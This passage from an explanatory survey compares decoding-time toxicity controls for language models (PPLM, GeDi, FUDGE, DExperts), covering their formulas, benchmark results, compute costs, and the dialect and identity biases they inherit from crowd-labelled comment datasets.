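Further pretraining can also take less compute than PPLM, because it is done once and the retrained model then runs at normal speed. Dathathri and colleagues had presented PPLM as a way to avoid the compute needed for retraining. Liu and colleagues took 14 hours and 35 minutes to train GPT-2 Large on 92 million tokens. At that rate, their own further pretraining, three epochs over 63 million tokens, would take about 30 hours. PPLM takes as long on the same GPU to generate about 4,300 continuations of 20 tokens. PPLM therefore saves compute for someone who wants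 to try many attributes on a few texts each, but retraining would soon take less for a permanent toxicity control on a model in regular use.

### A second test finds almost no effect

In 2021, Liu and colleagues found almost no reduction in toxicity with PPLM. On non-toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity went from 0.527 to 0.520, and toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.518. The small sample of 1,000 prompts doesn't explain the difference from Gehman and colleagues' result. The margin of error is about 0.015 for the first measure and 0.03 for the second, so a reduction close to theirs would have been obvious. A change in Perspective is also unlikely to explain it, because the two papers report similar scores for unsteered text.

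PPLM's updates made the text less predictable, raising its perplexity from 25.45 to 32.58, but did not make it less toxic.

Liu and colleagues cite the earlier paper to support the point that PPLM needs a lot of computation, but they don't discuss the conflict between the results. The two tests differed in several ways.

| | Gehman and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model with PPLM | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 Large |
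| Unsteered model | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 Large |
| Continuations per prompt | 10 with PPLM, 25 without | 25 for both |
| Choice of tokens | Top 10 with PPLM, nucleus of 0.9 without | Nucleus of 0.9 for both |
| Step size | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Updates per token | 10 | 10 |
| Toxicity classifier | The one released with PPLM | Retrained on the same data for the larger model |

The number of continuations could account for up to four fifths of the drop in the first test. If all non-toxic prompts carried equal risk, unsteered GPT-2's toxicity probability would fall from 0.48 to 0.23 with only 10 continuations. Risk varies between prompts, so the real figure would be higher than 0.23. PPLM's figure was 0.17, so the number of continuations can't account for the whole drop.

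The rest may come from how the programs chose tokens. With PPLM, Gehman and colleagues drew only from the ten most likely tokens at each step. Without it, they used nucleus sampling, which can allow hundreds of tokens when the next word is hard to predict. PPLM could therefore never choose a swear word ranked fifteenth, though unsteered GPT-2 could. Restricting GPT-2 to its top ten tokens might have made its text less toxic even without steering. When Liu and colleagues used the same number of continuations and the same sampling method with and without PPLM, its advantage nearly disappeared.

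Model size is the only difference with some direct evidence. Gehman and colleagues found the small and medium versions of GPT-2 similarly toxic without steering, so the mismatch between their two models probably mattered little. Neither group tested whether PPLM loses its effect on larger models, but Krause and colleagues' sentiment experiment suggests that it can still work on them. On GPT-2 XL, which is larger still, human raters gave PPLM's texts an average positivity of 3.53 out of 5 when it steered towards positive sentiment and 2.62 when it steered towards negative, compared with 3.18 for unsteered text. That experiment used only 50 prompts and always chose the most likely token, so it is weak evidence about toxicity.

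Step size doesn't seem to explain the difference between the two tests' results. Liu and colleagues used a step ten times as large as Gehman and colleagues did in the first test, which should have strengthened the control. The smaller step, 0.02, may even have been too small. Gehman and colleagues used the published settings with Hugging Face's version of PPLM, one of the versions that Dathathri and colleagues advise users to retune. The example command for steering towards a topic on their repository page uses a step of 0.03, three times the usual value in the paper. If 0.02 was too weak, the drop in the first test is more likely to have come from sampling.

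A step of 0.20 could also have been too large, pushing the cache so far that the classifier's gradients were no longer very informative, although Krause and colleagues got their sentiment results with a step of 0.25. Liu and colleagues had chosen 0.20 over both smaller and larger values, but they used only twenty prompts. With that few, expected maximum toxicity has a margin of error of about 0.1, so chance could easily have decided which of the twenty combinations looked best.

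The retrained classifier may also explain this result. If it had learned little, PPLM would change the text without making it less toxic. Liu and colleagues followed the original recipe and used the same comments, but they don't report the classifier's accuracy.

Neither group tested any of these explanations separately, apart from the comparison of the small and medium models. Most likely, differences in sampling produced most of the reduction in the first test, and PPLM itself had at most a modest effect on ordinary prompts. The original PPLM paper's result for ordinary prompts, a fall from 15 toxic texts out of 150 to 10, is compatible with this.

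The missing experiment would run unsteered GPT-2 medium on the same 10,000 prompts, generating 10 continuations for each and sampling only from the ten most likely tokens at each step. Because it doesn't involve PPLM, it would be quick. At the speed Gehman and colleagues measured for ordinary generation, allowing for the larger model, it would take one GPU less than a day.

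## Small language models as guides, 2020 and 2021: GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts

Bayes' rule needs only the base model's next-token probabilities and a rating for each candidate token, so it doesn't require PPLM's slow updates to the model's internal state. Three methods from 2020 and 2021, GeDi, FUDGE and DExperts, returned to this simpler scheme. They don't modify the base model's key-value cache or run backward passes, and they get their ratings from one or two extra networks, which are usually smaller than the base model.

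Guiding GPT-2 with an ordinary classifier is slow because the classifier has to process every possible next token separately, and GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 of them. A classifier built on a GPT-style model can store its results for the earlier text, but it still needs one forward pass per candidate, or about a million passes for a 20-token continuation. BERT, a common type of classifier, is even slower because its results for each token also depend on the tokens that follow. Krause and colleagues point out in their 2020 preprint that it would have to process the whole text again for every candidate.

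A small enough classifier can rate every possible next token in reasonable time. In the 2021 published version of their paper, Krause and colleagues ran a small LSTM, an older and lighter type of network, on every token in the vocabulary. The LSTM was slightly slower than GeDi and used more memory. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, a separate toxicity classifier flagged 18% of the texts steered by the LSTM and 8% of those steered by GeDi, at the same perplexity. With so few prompts, the difference is only just statistically significant, but it suggests that a network light enough to run 50,000 times per token gives poorer ratings.

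### GeDi: two passes for the whole vocabulary

A single forward pass of a language model produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. GeDi, short for "generative discriminator", turns these probabilities into ratings using a class-conditional language model, which is trained to write text of a stated class. Krause and colleagues made one by fine-tuning GPT-2 medium on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset. They marked each comment with the code "clean" or "dirty", so the model learned to predict how each kind of comment continues.

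To rate the candidates for the next token, GeDi runs this model on the text so far, once with each code. The two passes can run in parallel. If the text so far fits both classes equally well, Bayes' rule gives the rating of a candidate w as

p(non-toxic | text, w) = p(w | clean) / ( p(w | clean) + p(w | dirty) )

In the referee example, suppose the two passes give the probabilities below, with the rest of each distribution going to other words.

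| Candidate | With "clean" | With "dirty" | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95 |
| loud | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.08 / 0.10 = 0.80 |
| idiot | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05 |

These are the ratings that the first section assumed, and the same two passes also cover the other 50,254 tokens.

When the earlier text does favour one class, the formula uses the probability of the whole text under each code instead of the probability of the last token alone. This adds almost no work, because the program keeps a running product of token probabilities for each code and multiplies it by the probability of each new token.

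Dividing one prediction by the sum of both also removes much of the training data's style. Krause and colleagues illustrate this with a guide trained on film reviews. It gives "cinematic" a high probability in both positive and negative reviews, so the word is rated a neutral 0.5 and the guide doesn't push other kinds of text towards film criticism. For the same reason, a toxicity guide shouldn't make GPT-2 write like an internet commenter.

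### The exponent, the filter and the training loss

In a long text, the running products cause a problem. Small differences between the two codes accumulate until every candidate gets a rating close to 0, or every candidate gets one close to 1, and the ratings no longer distinguish between them. Krause and colleagues therefore take the t-th root of each product, where t is the number of tokens so far:

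p(non-toxic | text) = p(text | clean)^(1/t) / ( p(text | clean)^(1/t) + p(text | dirty)^(1/t) )

The root also shrinks the effect of the newest token. If the candidate is the fifth token and the first four favour neither class, the ratings of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.05 become 0.64, 0.57 and 0.36. GeDi makes up for this by raising each rating to a power ω (omega), its control strength:

steered(w) ∝ p(w) · p(non-toxic | text, w)^ω

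To detoxify GPT-2, Krause and colleagues set ω to 30. In the example, this gives "fair" a probability of 98.5% and "loud" 1.5%, while the probability of "idiot" drops to about one in a hundred million.

Under this formula, a fixed ω has less effect as the text grows. If the same three words were candidates for the hundredth token, after 99 neutral ones, their ratings would be 0.507, 0.503 and 0.493. An exponent of 30 would reduce the probability of "idiot" only from 20% to about 10%.

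GeDi's second mechanism, a token filter, is less affected by this because it ranks the candidates by rating, and taking a root doesn't change their order. Starting from the highest-rated token, it keeps just enough candidates to make up at least 20% of the steered probability and discards the rest. In the referee example it would keep only "fair", whether the word came fifth or hundredth. The filter can therefore remove harmless words such as "loud". The 2020 preprint exempted any token rated above a threshold, usually 0.8, since there is little reason to remove a token that is very likely harmless.

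Krause and colleagues tested the exponent and the filter separately and together on the same 100 prompts, with settings that gave similar perplexity. The toxicity classifier flagged 13% of texts with the exponent alone, 24% with the filter alone and 8% with both. The difference between 13% and 8% could easily be due to chance, so the exponent seems to account for most of the reduction in toxicity, though it had to be set to 150 when used alone.

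The preprint also proposed a special way to train the guide. Ordinary training minimises the generative loss L_g, which is the average of −log p(token | earlier tokens, code). This rewards the model for predicting comments, but not directly for telling the two classes apart. Krause and colleagues added a discriminative loss L_d, the average of −log p(correct label | text), where the label's probability comes from Bayes' rule as above. The combined loss is

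L = λ · L_g + (1 − λ) · L_d

with λ = 0.6 for the toxicity guide. The mixed loss made the guides better classifiers in other tasks, but it didn't make the steered text less toxic. On a scale from 1 to 3, human raters gave GPT-2 XL an average toxicity of 1.45, against 1.17 with the mixed loss and 1.13 with ordinary training.

The mixed loss also caused some detoxified texts to stop in the middle of a sentence, probably because the guide couldn't rate a text as safely non-toxic until it had ended, which favored ending early. Krause and colleagues fixed this by adding a bias equivalent to assuming at the start that the text has an 88% chance of being non-toxic. For the 2021 version they returned to the ordinary loss.

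### FUDGE: a classifier for unfinished text

*FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) kept the ordinary classifier but changed its training data and ran it on fewer candidates. Yang and Klein reasoned that a classifier trained only on complete texts isn't suited to rating incomplete ones.

FUDGE, short for "Future Discriminators for Generation", trains its classifier on every opening of every labelled text and gives each opening the label of the finished text. If "He called the referee an idiot" is in the training data with the label "toxic", then "He", "He called" and "He called the referee" are labelled toxic too. "He called the referee fair" supplies the same openings with the opposite label. From many such examples, the classifier learns how often a given opening leads to a toxic text. FUDGE can therefore act before any abuse appears, and could, for example, lower the probability of "full of",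 one of the harmless phrases that set off abuse in Gehman and colleagues' test.

This is also the quantity that Bayes' rule requires when a program applies it one token at a time:

steered(w) ∝ p(w) · p(finished text will be non-toxic | text, w)

With a perfect classifier, the generated texts would follow p(x|a) exactly. But the classifier would have to predict how the base model's own texts end, whereas most labelled abuse comes from online comments. Yang and Klein avoided this mismatch in two of their three tasks by training on 10 million texts that GPT-2 had written, which they could label automatically. Toxicity can't be labelled as simply.

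FUDGE limits the number of passes by rating only the base model's 200 most likely candidates and discarding the rest. The classifier is usually a small LSTM, so 200 ratings take little compute. In a test of topic control, the number of related words per text was 0.54 with 100 candidates, 0.59 with 200 and 0.61 with 400, so a longer list would have added little. For toxicity, discarding candidates doesn't risk letting abuse through, because a discarded token can't appear in the text.

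Yang and Klein tested FUDGE on completing rhyming couplets, keeping to a topic and making translations more formal. They mention toxicity only as a possible use and didn't test it. Human raters found 74% of FUDGE's texts on topic and 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE wrote its 420 texts in 15 minutes, while PPLM took a few hours. In the couplet task, FUDGE met all the rules of metre and rhyme in 44% of cases and PPLM in none. Yang and Klein suspect that the base model's last hidden layer, the only input to PPLM's classifier, doesn't hold the necessary information in an accessible form. FUDGE's classifier processes the text itself.

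*PREADD* (Pei, Yang and Klein, 2023) tested FUDGE on toxicity as a baseline for a newer method. The base model was Meta's OPT with 6.7 billion parameters, and the classifier was a 125-million-parameter OPT model trained on the toxicity scores in *RealToxicityPrompts*. FUDGE lowered the average toxicity score from 0.152 to 0.128 on 1,000 random prompts. On the 1,000 most toxic prompts, it lowered the score from 0.375 to 0.355, a reduction of only 5%.

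Even these small reductions may not come entirely from the classifier, because FUDGE drew from only the 100 most likely tokens, while the unsteered model could draw from its whole vocabulary. On the other hand, the original FUDGE has no parameter for adjusting how strongly the classifier steers the output. Yang and Klein note that adding one would be easy, but they chose not to because it would depart from Bayes' rule. GeDi's exponent of 30 departs from the rule a great deal, which may be much of the reason GeDi reduces toxicity more.

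### DExperts: adding and subtracting logits

DExperts, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two separate language models instead of one model with two codes. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2, the expert, on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had marked as toxic. They fine-tuned another, the anti-expert, on about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic. With p⁺ and p⁻ as the two models' probabilities, the steered distribution is

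steered(w) ∝ p(w) · ( p⁺(w) / p⁻(w) )^α

A token becomes more likely if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does, and less likely if the expert gives it a lower one. The control strength α sets the size of the effect.

In terms of logits, the formula is even simpler. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token in the vocabulary. Taking the logarithm of the formula therefore gives z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) plus a constant, and the softmax cancels the constant:

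steered distribution = softmax( z + α(z⁺ − z⁻) )

At each step, the program runs each of the three models once, subtracts one guide's logits from the other's, multiplies the result by α and adds it to the base model's logits.

Liu and colleagues set α to 2 for toxicity. In the referee example, with the same probabilities as before, the results are as follows.

| Candidate | Base model | Expert / anti-expert | Ratio squared | Product | After steering |
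|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fair | 0.50 | 0.19 / 0.01 = 19 | 361 | 180.5 | 0.974 |
| loud | 0.30 | 0.08 / 0.02 = 4 | 16 | 4.8 | 0.026 |
| idiot | 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.19 = 0.053 | 0.0028 | 0.00055 | 0.000003 |

The probability of "idiot" falls to about three in a million. The probability of "loud" falls from 30% to 2.6%, even though the expert gives it four times the probability that the anti-expert does.

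DExperts and GeDi use the same comparison in different forms. GeDi multiplies by a rating that can't exceed 1, while the ratio in DExperts has no upper limit. The lack of a limit can cause problems with very rare tokens, where both guides' probabilities are tiny and their ratio is unreliable. Suppose the base model gives a nonsensical fragment a probability of one in a million, the expert one in 10,000 and the anti-expert one in 100 million. The ratio is 10,000 and its square is 100 million, so multiplying by the base model's probability gives 100. The fragment would then have about a 35% chance of being chosen, compared with the 180.5 for "fair".

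Liu and colleagues prevent this by cutting the base model's candidate list before adding the guides. They keep the smallest set of top tokens whose base-model probabilities add up to at least 0.9, set every other logit to minus infinity and then apply the formula. The guides can reorder the remaining tokens but can't bring back the improbable ones that were cut. If they made the cut after steering, the fragment in the example would survive because it would already rank second.

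The method also works without an expert, using only the base model and a model of toxic text. Liu and colleagues tested this version, in which the base model takes the expert's place and the logits become (1 + α)z − αz⁻.

### How far toxicity fell

Liu and colleagues also ran GeDi and DExperts in the test where PPLM had almost no effect, using all 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They used the guide released by GeDi's developers, with the recommended settings. Times are in seconds per continuation of up to 20 tokens.

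| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.520 | 0.094 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.276 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 0.248 |
| DExperts, small guides | 0.302 | 0.118 | 0.186 |
| DExperts, medium guides | 0.307 | 0.125 | 0.240 |
| DExperts, large guides | 0.314 | 0.128 | 0.334 |

GeDi more than halved the toxicity probability, and DExperts cut it by about three quarters. The small guides with 124 million parameters each worked at least as well as guides the size of the base model and took little more than half the time, but perplexity was somewhat higher.

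Liu and colleagues conclude that adding the guides' logits directly works better than first turning them into class probabilities. With guides of the same size, DExperts ran slightly faster than GeDi and produced text that was less toxic and more fluent, as measured by perplexity. But the two methods' guides were trained on different data, and each method was tested at only one strength, so how each method uses the logits may not explain the whole difference.

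Human raters saw a smaller benefit. On 120 random prompts, they judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. This is consistent with the automatic scores because most continuations from either system are harmless. A comparison of random pairs will therefore often show no difference, while toxicity probability depends on the most toxic of 25 continuations.

Krause and colleagues ran their own test with GPT-2 XL for the 2021 version of their paper. They generated ten continuations for each of 5,000 prompts and scored them with Perspective. Human raters then judged single continuations of 100 nontoxic prompts that tended to lead to toxic text.

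| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxic according to human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unsteered | 0.25 | 0.98 | 49% |
| PPLM | 0.15 | 0.94 | 30% |
| GeDi | 0.04 | 0.89 | 16% |

GeDi had a large effect on non-toxic prompts but a small one on toxic prompts, 89% of which still produced at least one toxic continuation out of ten. Liu and colleagues didn't test DExperts on toxic prompts.

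The PPLM results may help explain why the two earlier tests of that method conflict. The 2020 preprint did not test PPLM on toxicity. In this test, PPLM cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts by two fifths, with the same model and number of continuations as the unsteered baseline. Because Liu and colleagues had used the same step size, a poorly trained classifier is a more likely explanation for their result. The unsteered model scored 0.25, about half of what Gehman and colleagues measured with 25 continuations. This also supports the suspicion that much of the drop they reported for PPLM came from drawing only ten continuations.

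Both groups also found that a guide works better when its predictions for toxic and non-toxic text are compared to steer another model than when it writes the text itself. When Liu and colleagues let the non-toxic expert write the continuations, the toxicity probability was 0.464, only slightly lower than unsteered GPT-2's 0.520. Krause and colleagues had their guide write with the "clean" code, always choosing the most likely token. On non-toxic prompts, 10% of its continuations were toxic, compared with 5% for GPT-2 XL alone and 1% for GPT-2 XL steered by the guide. On the provocative prompts, human raters judged 37% of the guide's texts toxic, compared with 60% for GPT-2 XL alone and 27% with steering. This is probably because a model trained on non-toxic comments still writes in the style of a comment, and only comparing its predictions with those for toxic comments cancels out that style.

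### Steering models behind an API

These methods need only a model's output scores, so unlike PPLM, they can steer a model whose weights are private. In 2021, OpenAI's interface for GPT-3 returned the log-probabilities of the 100 most likely tokens at each step, and GeDi and DExperts both used it. The program rescored those 100 tokens, drew one, appended it to the prompt and sent a new request for the next token.

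Liu and colleagues steered GPT-3 Ada, one of the smaller versions, with guides built on GPT-2 Large. Ada's toxicity probability fell from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same as for GPT-2. Krause and colleagues steered the largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, using a guide about 500 times smaller. On the provocative prompts, the share of texts that human raters considered toxic fell from 57% to 21%. They raised ω from 30 to 90 for this test because the steering had to be more aggressive with only 100 candidates.

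### What the guides cost

GeDi took 0.095 seconds per token with GPT-2 XL, 58% longer than the 0.060 seconds the model took alone. In Liu and colleagues' test with the smaller GPT-2 Large, GeDi nearly tripled the time. The proportional slowdown was greater mainly because the time a guide adds doesn't depend on the size of the base model. The time PPLM adds does grow with the base model.

Parameter count predicts speed only roughly. The two small DExperts guides together have a third as many parameters as GPT-2 Large, yet they doubled the time per continuation. The main reason is probably that they have two thirds as many layers as GPT-2 Large, and a GPU has to run layers one after another.

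*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in larger models. It applied the DExperts formula to Meta's Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, using the 7-billion-parameter chat model as the expert and the untuned model of that size as the anti-expert. To generate 512 tokens, the 13-billion-parameter chat model took 16 seconds and the steered model of the same size took 41, about 2.5 times as long. At 70 billion parameters, the times were 56 and 88 seconds, a slowdown of about 1.6 times. When the researchers ran the three models at the same time on separate GPUs, the slowdown almost disappeared, but this required three GPUs instead of one.

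The test used lists of hateful sentences about a group of people, which an untuned model tends to continue. Steering reduced the share of toxic outputs from 70.4% to 0.1% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 67.4% to zero for the larger one. But this is a different kind of control from the one tested on GPT-2. The expert had been through general safety training, and in the published example the steered model refuses to continue the list instead of writing a harmless continuation. The small chat model also scored zero on its own, so the reason to steer a larger model with it is the larger model's greater knowledge and skill.

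The guides take up extra memory even when parallel hardware runs them alongside the base model. DExperts with large guides holds three models of 774 million parameters instead of one, while small guides add only a third of the base model's parameters. GeDi adds one model of 345 million parameters, but needs two key-value caches for it because it processes the text under two codes. FUDGE adds the least because its guide is a small LSTM.

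All three methods also require the guide and the base model to share a vocabulary, because the formulas combine the two models' scores token by token. GPT-2 guides could steer GPT-3 only because both use the same tokens. Unlike PPLM's classifier, a guide can be used with other base models that share its vocabulary.

Limited access to output scores has also become a practical problem. When Liu and colleagues tried their method on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the interface returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens and couldn't continue a partly written answer, so they could steer the model only on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter.

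## The labelled comments behind the controls, and the errors they pass on

PPLM, GeDi and DExperts steer in different ways, but each relies on a network that learned to distinguish toxic text from harmless text using online comments labelled by crowdworkers. Mistakes in those labels, and gaps in the selection of comments, can therefore affect what the steered model writes.

### What a word list gets wrong

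A word list would make the labels unnecessary, but it works poorly. The word filter that Gehman and colleagues tested lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts only from 0.48 to 0.43. Lists miss insults made of ordinary words, and they block harmless text because whether a sentence is toxic depends on how it uses its words. HateCheck, a public set of test sentences, includes the hateful "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights", and a list has to block both or neither because they share the word "queer".

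In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) used HateCheck to measure the false alarms and misses of a word filter. The filter flagged every English sentence containing a word from a large lexicon of offensive terms, from which they had removed very common words such as "people". It flagged 52.7% of harmless sentences that resembled hate speech, but only 39.3% of hateful sentences that contained no slurs, profanity or open insults. Putting the common words back reduced the misses from 60.7% to 45.7% but raised the false alarms to 70.2%.

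These sentences were deliberately difficult, and the lexicon was a partly automatic translation from Italian. A better list would make fewer errors on everyday text, but it still couldn't distinguish between the two sentences about queer people.

A classifier can learn to tell hateful uses of offensive words from harmless ones if its labelled training examples include enough of both. In their 2021 HateCheck paper, Röttger and colleagues tested four trained classifiers. All four handled harmless profanity almost perfectly, but they recognised only about 18% to 40% of harmless uses of reclaimed slurs. Sabadin and colleagues think this is because training data contains plenty of swearing for emphasis but few slurs used in solidarity.

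### Two sets of comments

The labelled comments came from two datasets that Jigsaw released for public competitions. One contains about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors discuss articles, rated by 5,000 crowdworkers. PPLM's classifier and GeDi's guide were trained on this set. DExperts used the other, Civil Comments, which has about 2 million comments. According to Hugging Face, these comments appeared on roughly 50 English-language news sites between 2015 and 2017, and the company that ran the comment system made them public when it closed.

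Jigsaw had raters mark each comment in Civil Comments as "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", according to *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019). Up to ten people rated most comments. The dataset stores the result as a proportion of raters, according to *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023).

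Training a guide requires turning these proportions into two classes. For DExperts, Liu and colleagues used comments that at least half of the raters had called toxic as one class and comments that none had called toxic as the other. They left out roughly 440,000 comments, more than a fifth of the dataset, that some but fewer than half of the raters had called toxic.

Leaving these out makes the contrast between the two guides clearer, but it removes comments people disagreed about, probably including many where context matters. The rule also hides disagreement within the toxic class. A comment still counts as toxic if eight raters misread its dialect and the two who speak that dialect don't.

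When raters labelled a reply, they couldn't see the comment it answered, according to TensorFlow's documentation. In a summary of its later research, Jigsaw reports that seeing the previous comment can make a reply seem more or less toxic, and can reverse a significant share of the labels, but that adding this context didn't seem to make classifiers more accurate. Jigsaw also found that raters' own identities affected how they rated comments about identity. Labelled comments can therefore teach a classifier how words combine within a comment, but not who is speaking to whom.

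### How many labels a control needs

The same comments can be used to train classifiers for many base models, but a PPLM classifier works only with the model whose hidden states it was trained on. Each hidden state is a vector of 1,024 numbers in GPT-2 medium and 1,280 in GPT-2 Large, so Liu and colleagues had to train a new classifier before they could test PPLM on the larger model. A new classifier would be needed even if the vectors were the same length, because models trained separately represent text in different ways. The 500th number in one model's vector has no particular relation to the 500th in another's.

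Liu and colleagues also tested how much labelled text DExperts needs. They trained pairs of GPT-2 Large guides with five amounts of text, from 40,960 tokens to 10.24 million, and measured the toxicity of the steered output on 1,000 prompts. The smallest amount was about 650 comments, less than 0.4% of the toxic text in the full dataset, and training took about three minutes on one GPU. Guides trained on this amount still reduced expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to about the level of GeDi, which had scored 0.363, and more data reduced it further.

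Only 8% of Civil Comments are toxic by majority vote, so raters would have to read about 8,000 randomly chosen comments to find 650 toxic ones. With ten raters per comment, that means about 80,000 individual ratings. A small organisation could still collect that many, which supports Liu and colleagues' suggestion that users could build anti-experts for their own definitions of harmful language. But the experiment measured only how far toxicity fell, so it doesn't show whether guides trained on so few comments would suppress more harmless text.

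### What the controls do to minority language

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested how toxicity controls affect harmless text by and about minorities. They used GPT-2 medium as the base model and trained every control on Civil Comments, leaving out comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. They compared four methods:

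- PPLM.
- GeDi, with a guide based on the smallest GPT-2.
- Further training of GPT-2 on non-toxic comments.
- Output filtering, which generates ten continuations and keeps the one that PPLM's classifier rates least toxic.

Xu and colleagues tested on tweets in African-American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, and on versions of the same tweets in what they call White-aligned English. Because the versions had the same content, differences between them should mostly reflect dialect. The researchers used Perspective to separate toxic tweets from harmless ones. They also collected 1,000 harmless tweets that mentioned a minority with a word such as "gay", "Muslim" or "Mexican".

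They first measured how well the steered models predicted these tweets. They left filtering out of this test because it doesn't change the model's predictions. With PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on harmless White-aligned tweets and 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities. This means PPLM cut the typical probability of the correct next token by about half in the White-aligned tweets and by more than three quarters in the tweets that mentioned minorities. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on African-American English.

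With GeDi, this gap grows with the control strength, ω. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues raised ω, the ratio rose to almost 400. They had to set ω to 0.3 for their main comparison because the recommended value of 30 made perplexity nearly infinite.

A few tokens to which the model assigns almost no probability can dominate perplexity, so a ratio of 400 doesn't mean that the steered model writes the dialect 400 times worse. If a control makes every tenth token a million times less likely and leaves the others unchanged, perplexity quadruples. Some of the increase on tweets about minorities may therefore come from words such as "gay" alone. That would still matter, because the steered model would rarely write those words.

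The second test measured the quality of generated text. Xu and colleagues took the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and had the models write 30 more tokens. They paired each continuation with one from unsteered GPT-2, and three crowdworkers per pair judged which was less toxic, more fluent, more on topic and closer in style to the prompt.

All four methods made the text less toxic but usually lowered its quality. More than 80% of the crowdworkers found GeDi's text less on topic than unsteered text, and every method except further training produced less fluent text. Quality was consistently lower for prompts in African-American English. Crowdworkers preferred GeDi's text for staying on topic half as often for these prompts as for White-aligned ones. In one example, GeDi continued the White-aligned version of a tweet with "so I said that she shouldn't wear" and the African-American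 version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

With only 50 prompts per dialect, the exact size of the difference is uncertain. The crowdworkers may also have judged fluency and style poorly in a dialect they didn't speak, a weakness that Xu and colleagues find in toxicity labels. But the perplexity test, which doesn't depend on these judgements, showed the same pattern. Welbl and colleagues also found that detoxification reduced coverage of marginalised groups.

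### Why the errors arise

Xu and colleagues blame two kinds of bias in the labelled comments. One is annotation bias, which arises when raters mistake an unfamiliar dialect for abuse. Sabadin and colleagues recount a 2019 study in which Sap and colleagues found that raters were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told it was probably in African-American English. In a later study, Sap and colleagues found that raters with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate the dialect as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

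Sampling bias can occur even when every label is correct. Many comments that mention a minority are attacks on it, so a classifier can learn to treat the mention as a sign of toxicity. In Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues found that 28.4% of comments mentioning homosexuality were labelled toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. By Bayes' rule, such mentions are about 4.6 times as common in toxic comments as in non-toxic ones, assuming that the comments checked for identity mentions resemble the rest.

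Suppose the two DExperts guides had learned only this difference in frequency. The expert would then give the word "gay" 4.6 times less probability than the anti-expert would. At the recommended strength of α = 2, DExperts would square that ratio, making the word about 21 times less likely, even in a harmless sentence. At α = 3, it would be about 95 times less likely. Real guides also take the rest of the sentence into account, so the effect should be smaller when the context is clearly friendly. But the calculation shows how a stronger control can greatly magnify a modest bias in the data.

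Xu and colleagues attribute part of the damage to domain shift, the difference between the news-site comments used for training and the tweets used for testing. This probably explains some of the increase in perplexity on White-aligned tweets, and it could explain some of the gap between the dialects. If few people wrote in African-American English on those news sites, a model would learn little about it even from perfectly labelled comments.

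The experiment can't separate these causes because it never varied the labels. All four methods gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to one control, but all four were trained on the same comments. A direct test would be to have speakers of the dialect relabel the comments, then retrain the controls and repeat the measurements. If the gap remained, the choice of comments would be the more likely cause.

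The standard benchmark is unlikely to reveal these errors, because Perspective grades it and tends to make them too. Hartmann and colleagues object that researchers often used Perspective both to label training data and to grade the resulting models. They cite DExperts as an example, although it used Perspective only for grading, and its guides learned from human ratings in Civil Comments. The objection still partly applies because those raters followed the guidelines that Jigsaw published for Perspective. A control that avoids African-American English will score better if the grader rates that dialect as toxic.

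### Attempts to correct the bias

Xu and colleagues suggest improving the labels, for example by telling raters which dialect a comment is in or asking them more specific questions than whether it is toxic. Both could make labelling more expensive. They also suggest training methods that correct for biased data, but note that the best ones available in 2021 were far from perfect. Some later controls avoid a separately trained classifier.

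Jigsaw had already tried to correct sampling bias in Perspective by adding harmless comments that contained words such as "gay". Borkan and colleagues compared the first version of the classifier with a corrected one on 77,000 simple test sentences. They measured how often a harmless sentence with a given identity word scored lower for toxicity than a toxic sentence without that word. For "homosexual", the first version ranked the two sentences correctly only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing, and the corrected version did so 91% of the time. For "gay", the figure rose from 57% to 84%.

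The correction worked less well on real comments. Results improved for most groups on short comments, where Jigsaw had added the most data, but changed little on the full set. They didn't improve for comments mentioning Black or Asian people, because Jigsaw hadn't added data for those groups.

### Do newer classifiers make the same errors?

Newer classifiers are often trained on the same comments. After Perspective closes, many researchers may turn to Detoxify, which Hartmann and colleagues call the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and, according to its documentation, rates profanity as toxic regardless of the writer's tone or intent.

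In 2024, commercial services also still confused mentions of a group with attacks on it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five of them that year. Google's moderation service flagged as toxic 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, half of them harmless, so at least 185 were false alarms. Perspective by then had the opposite problem. On a broader sample of statements about minorities, it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless ones but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones, which mostly avoided slurs.

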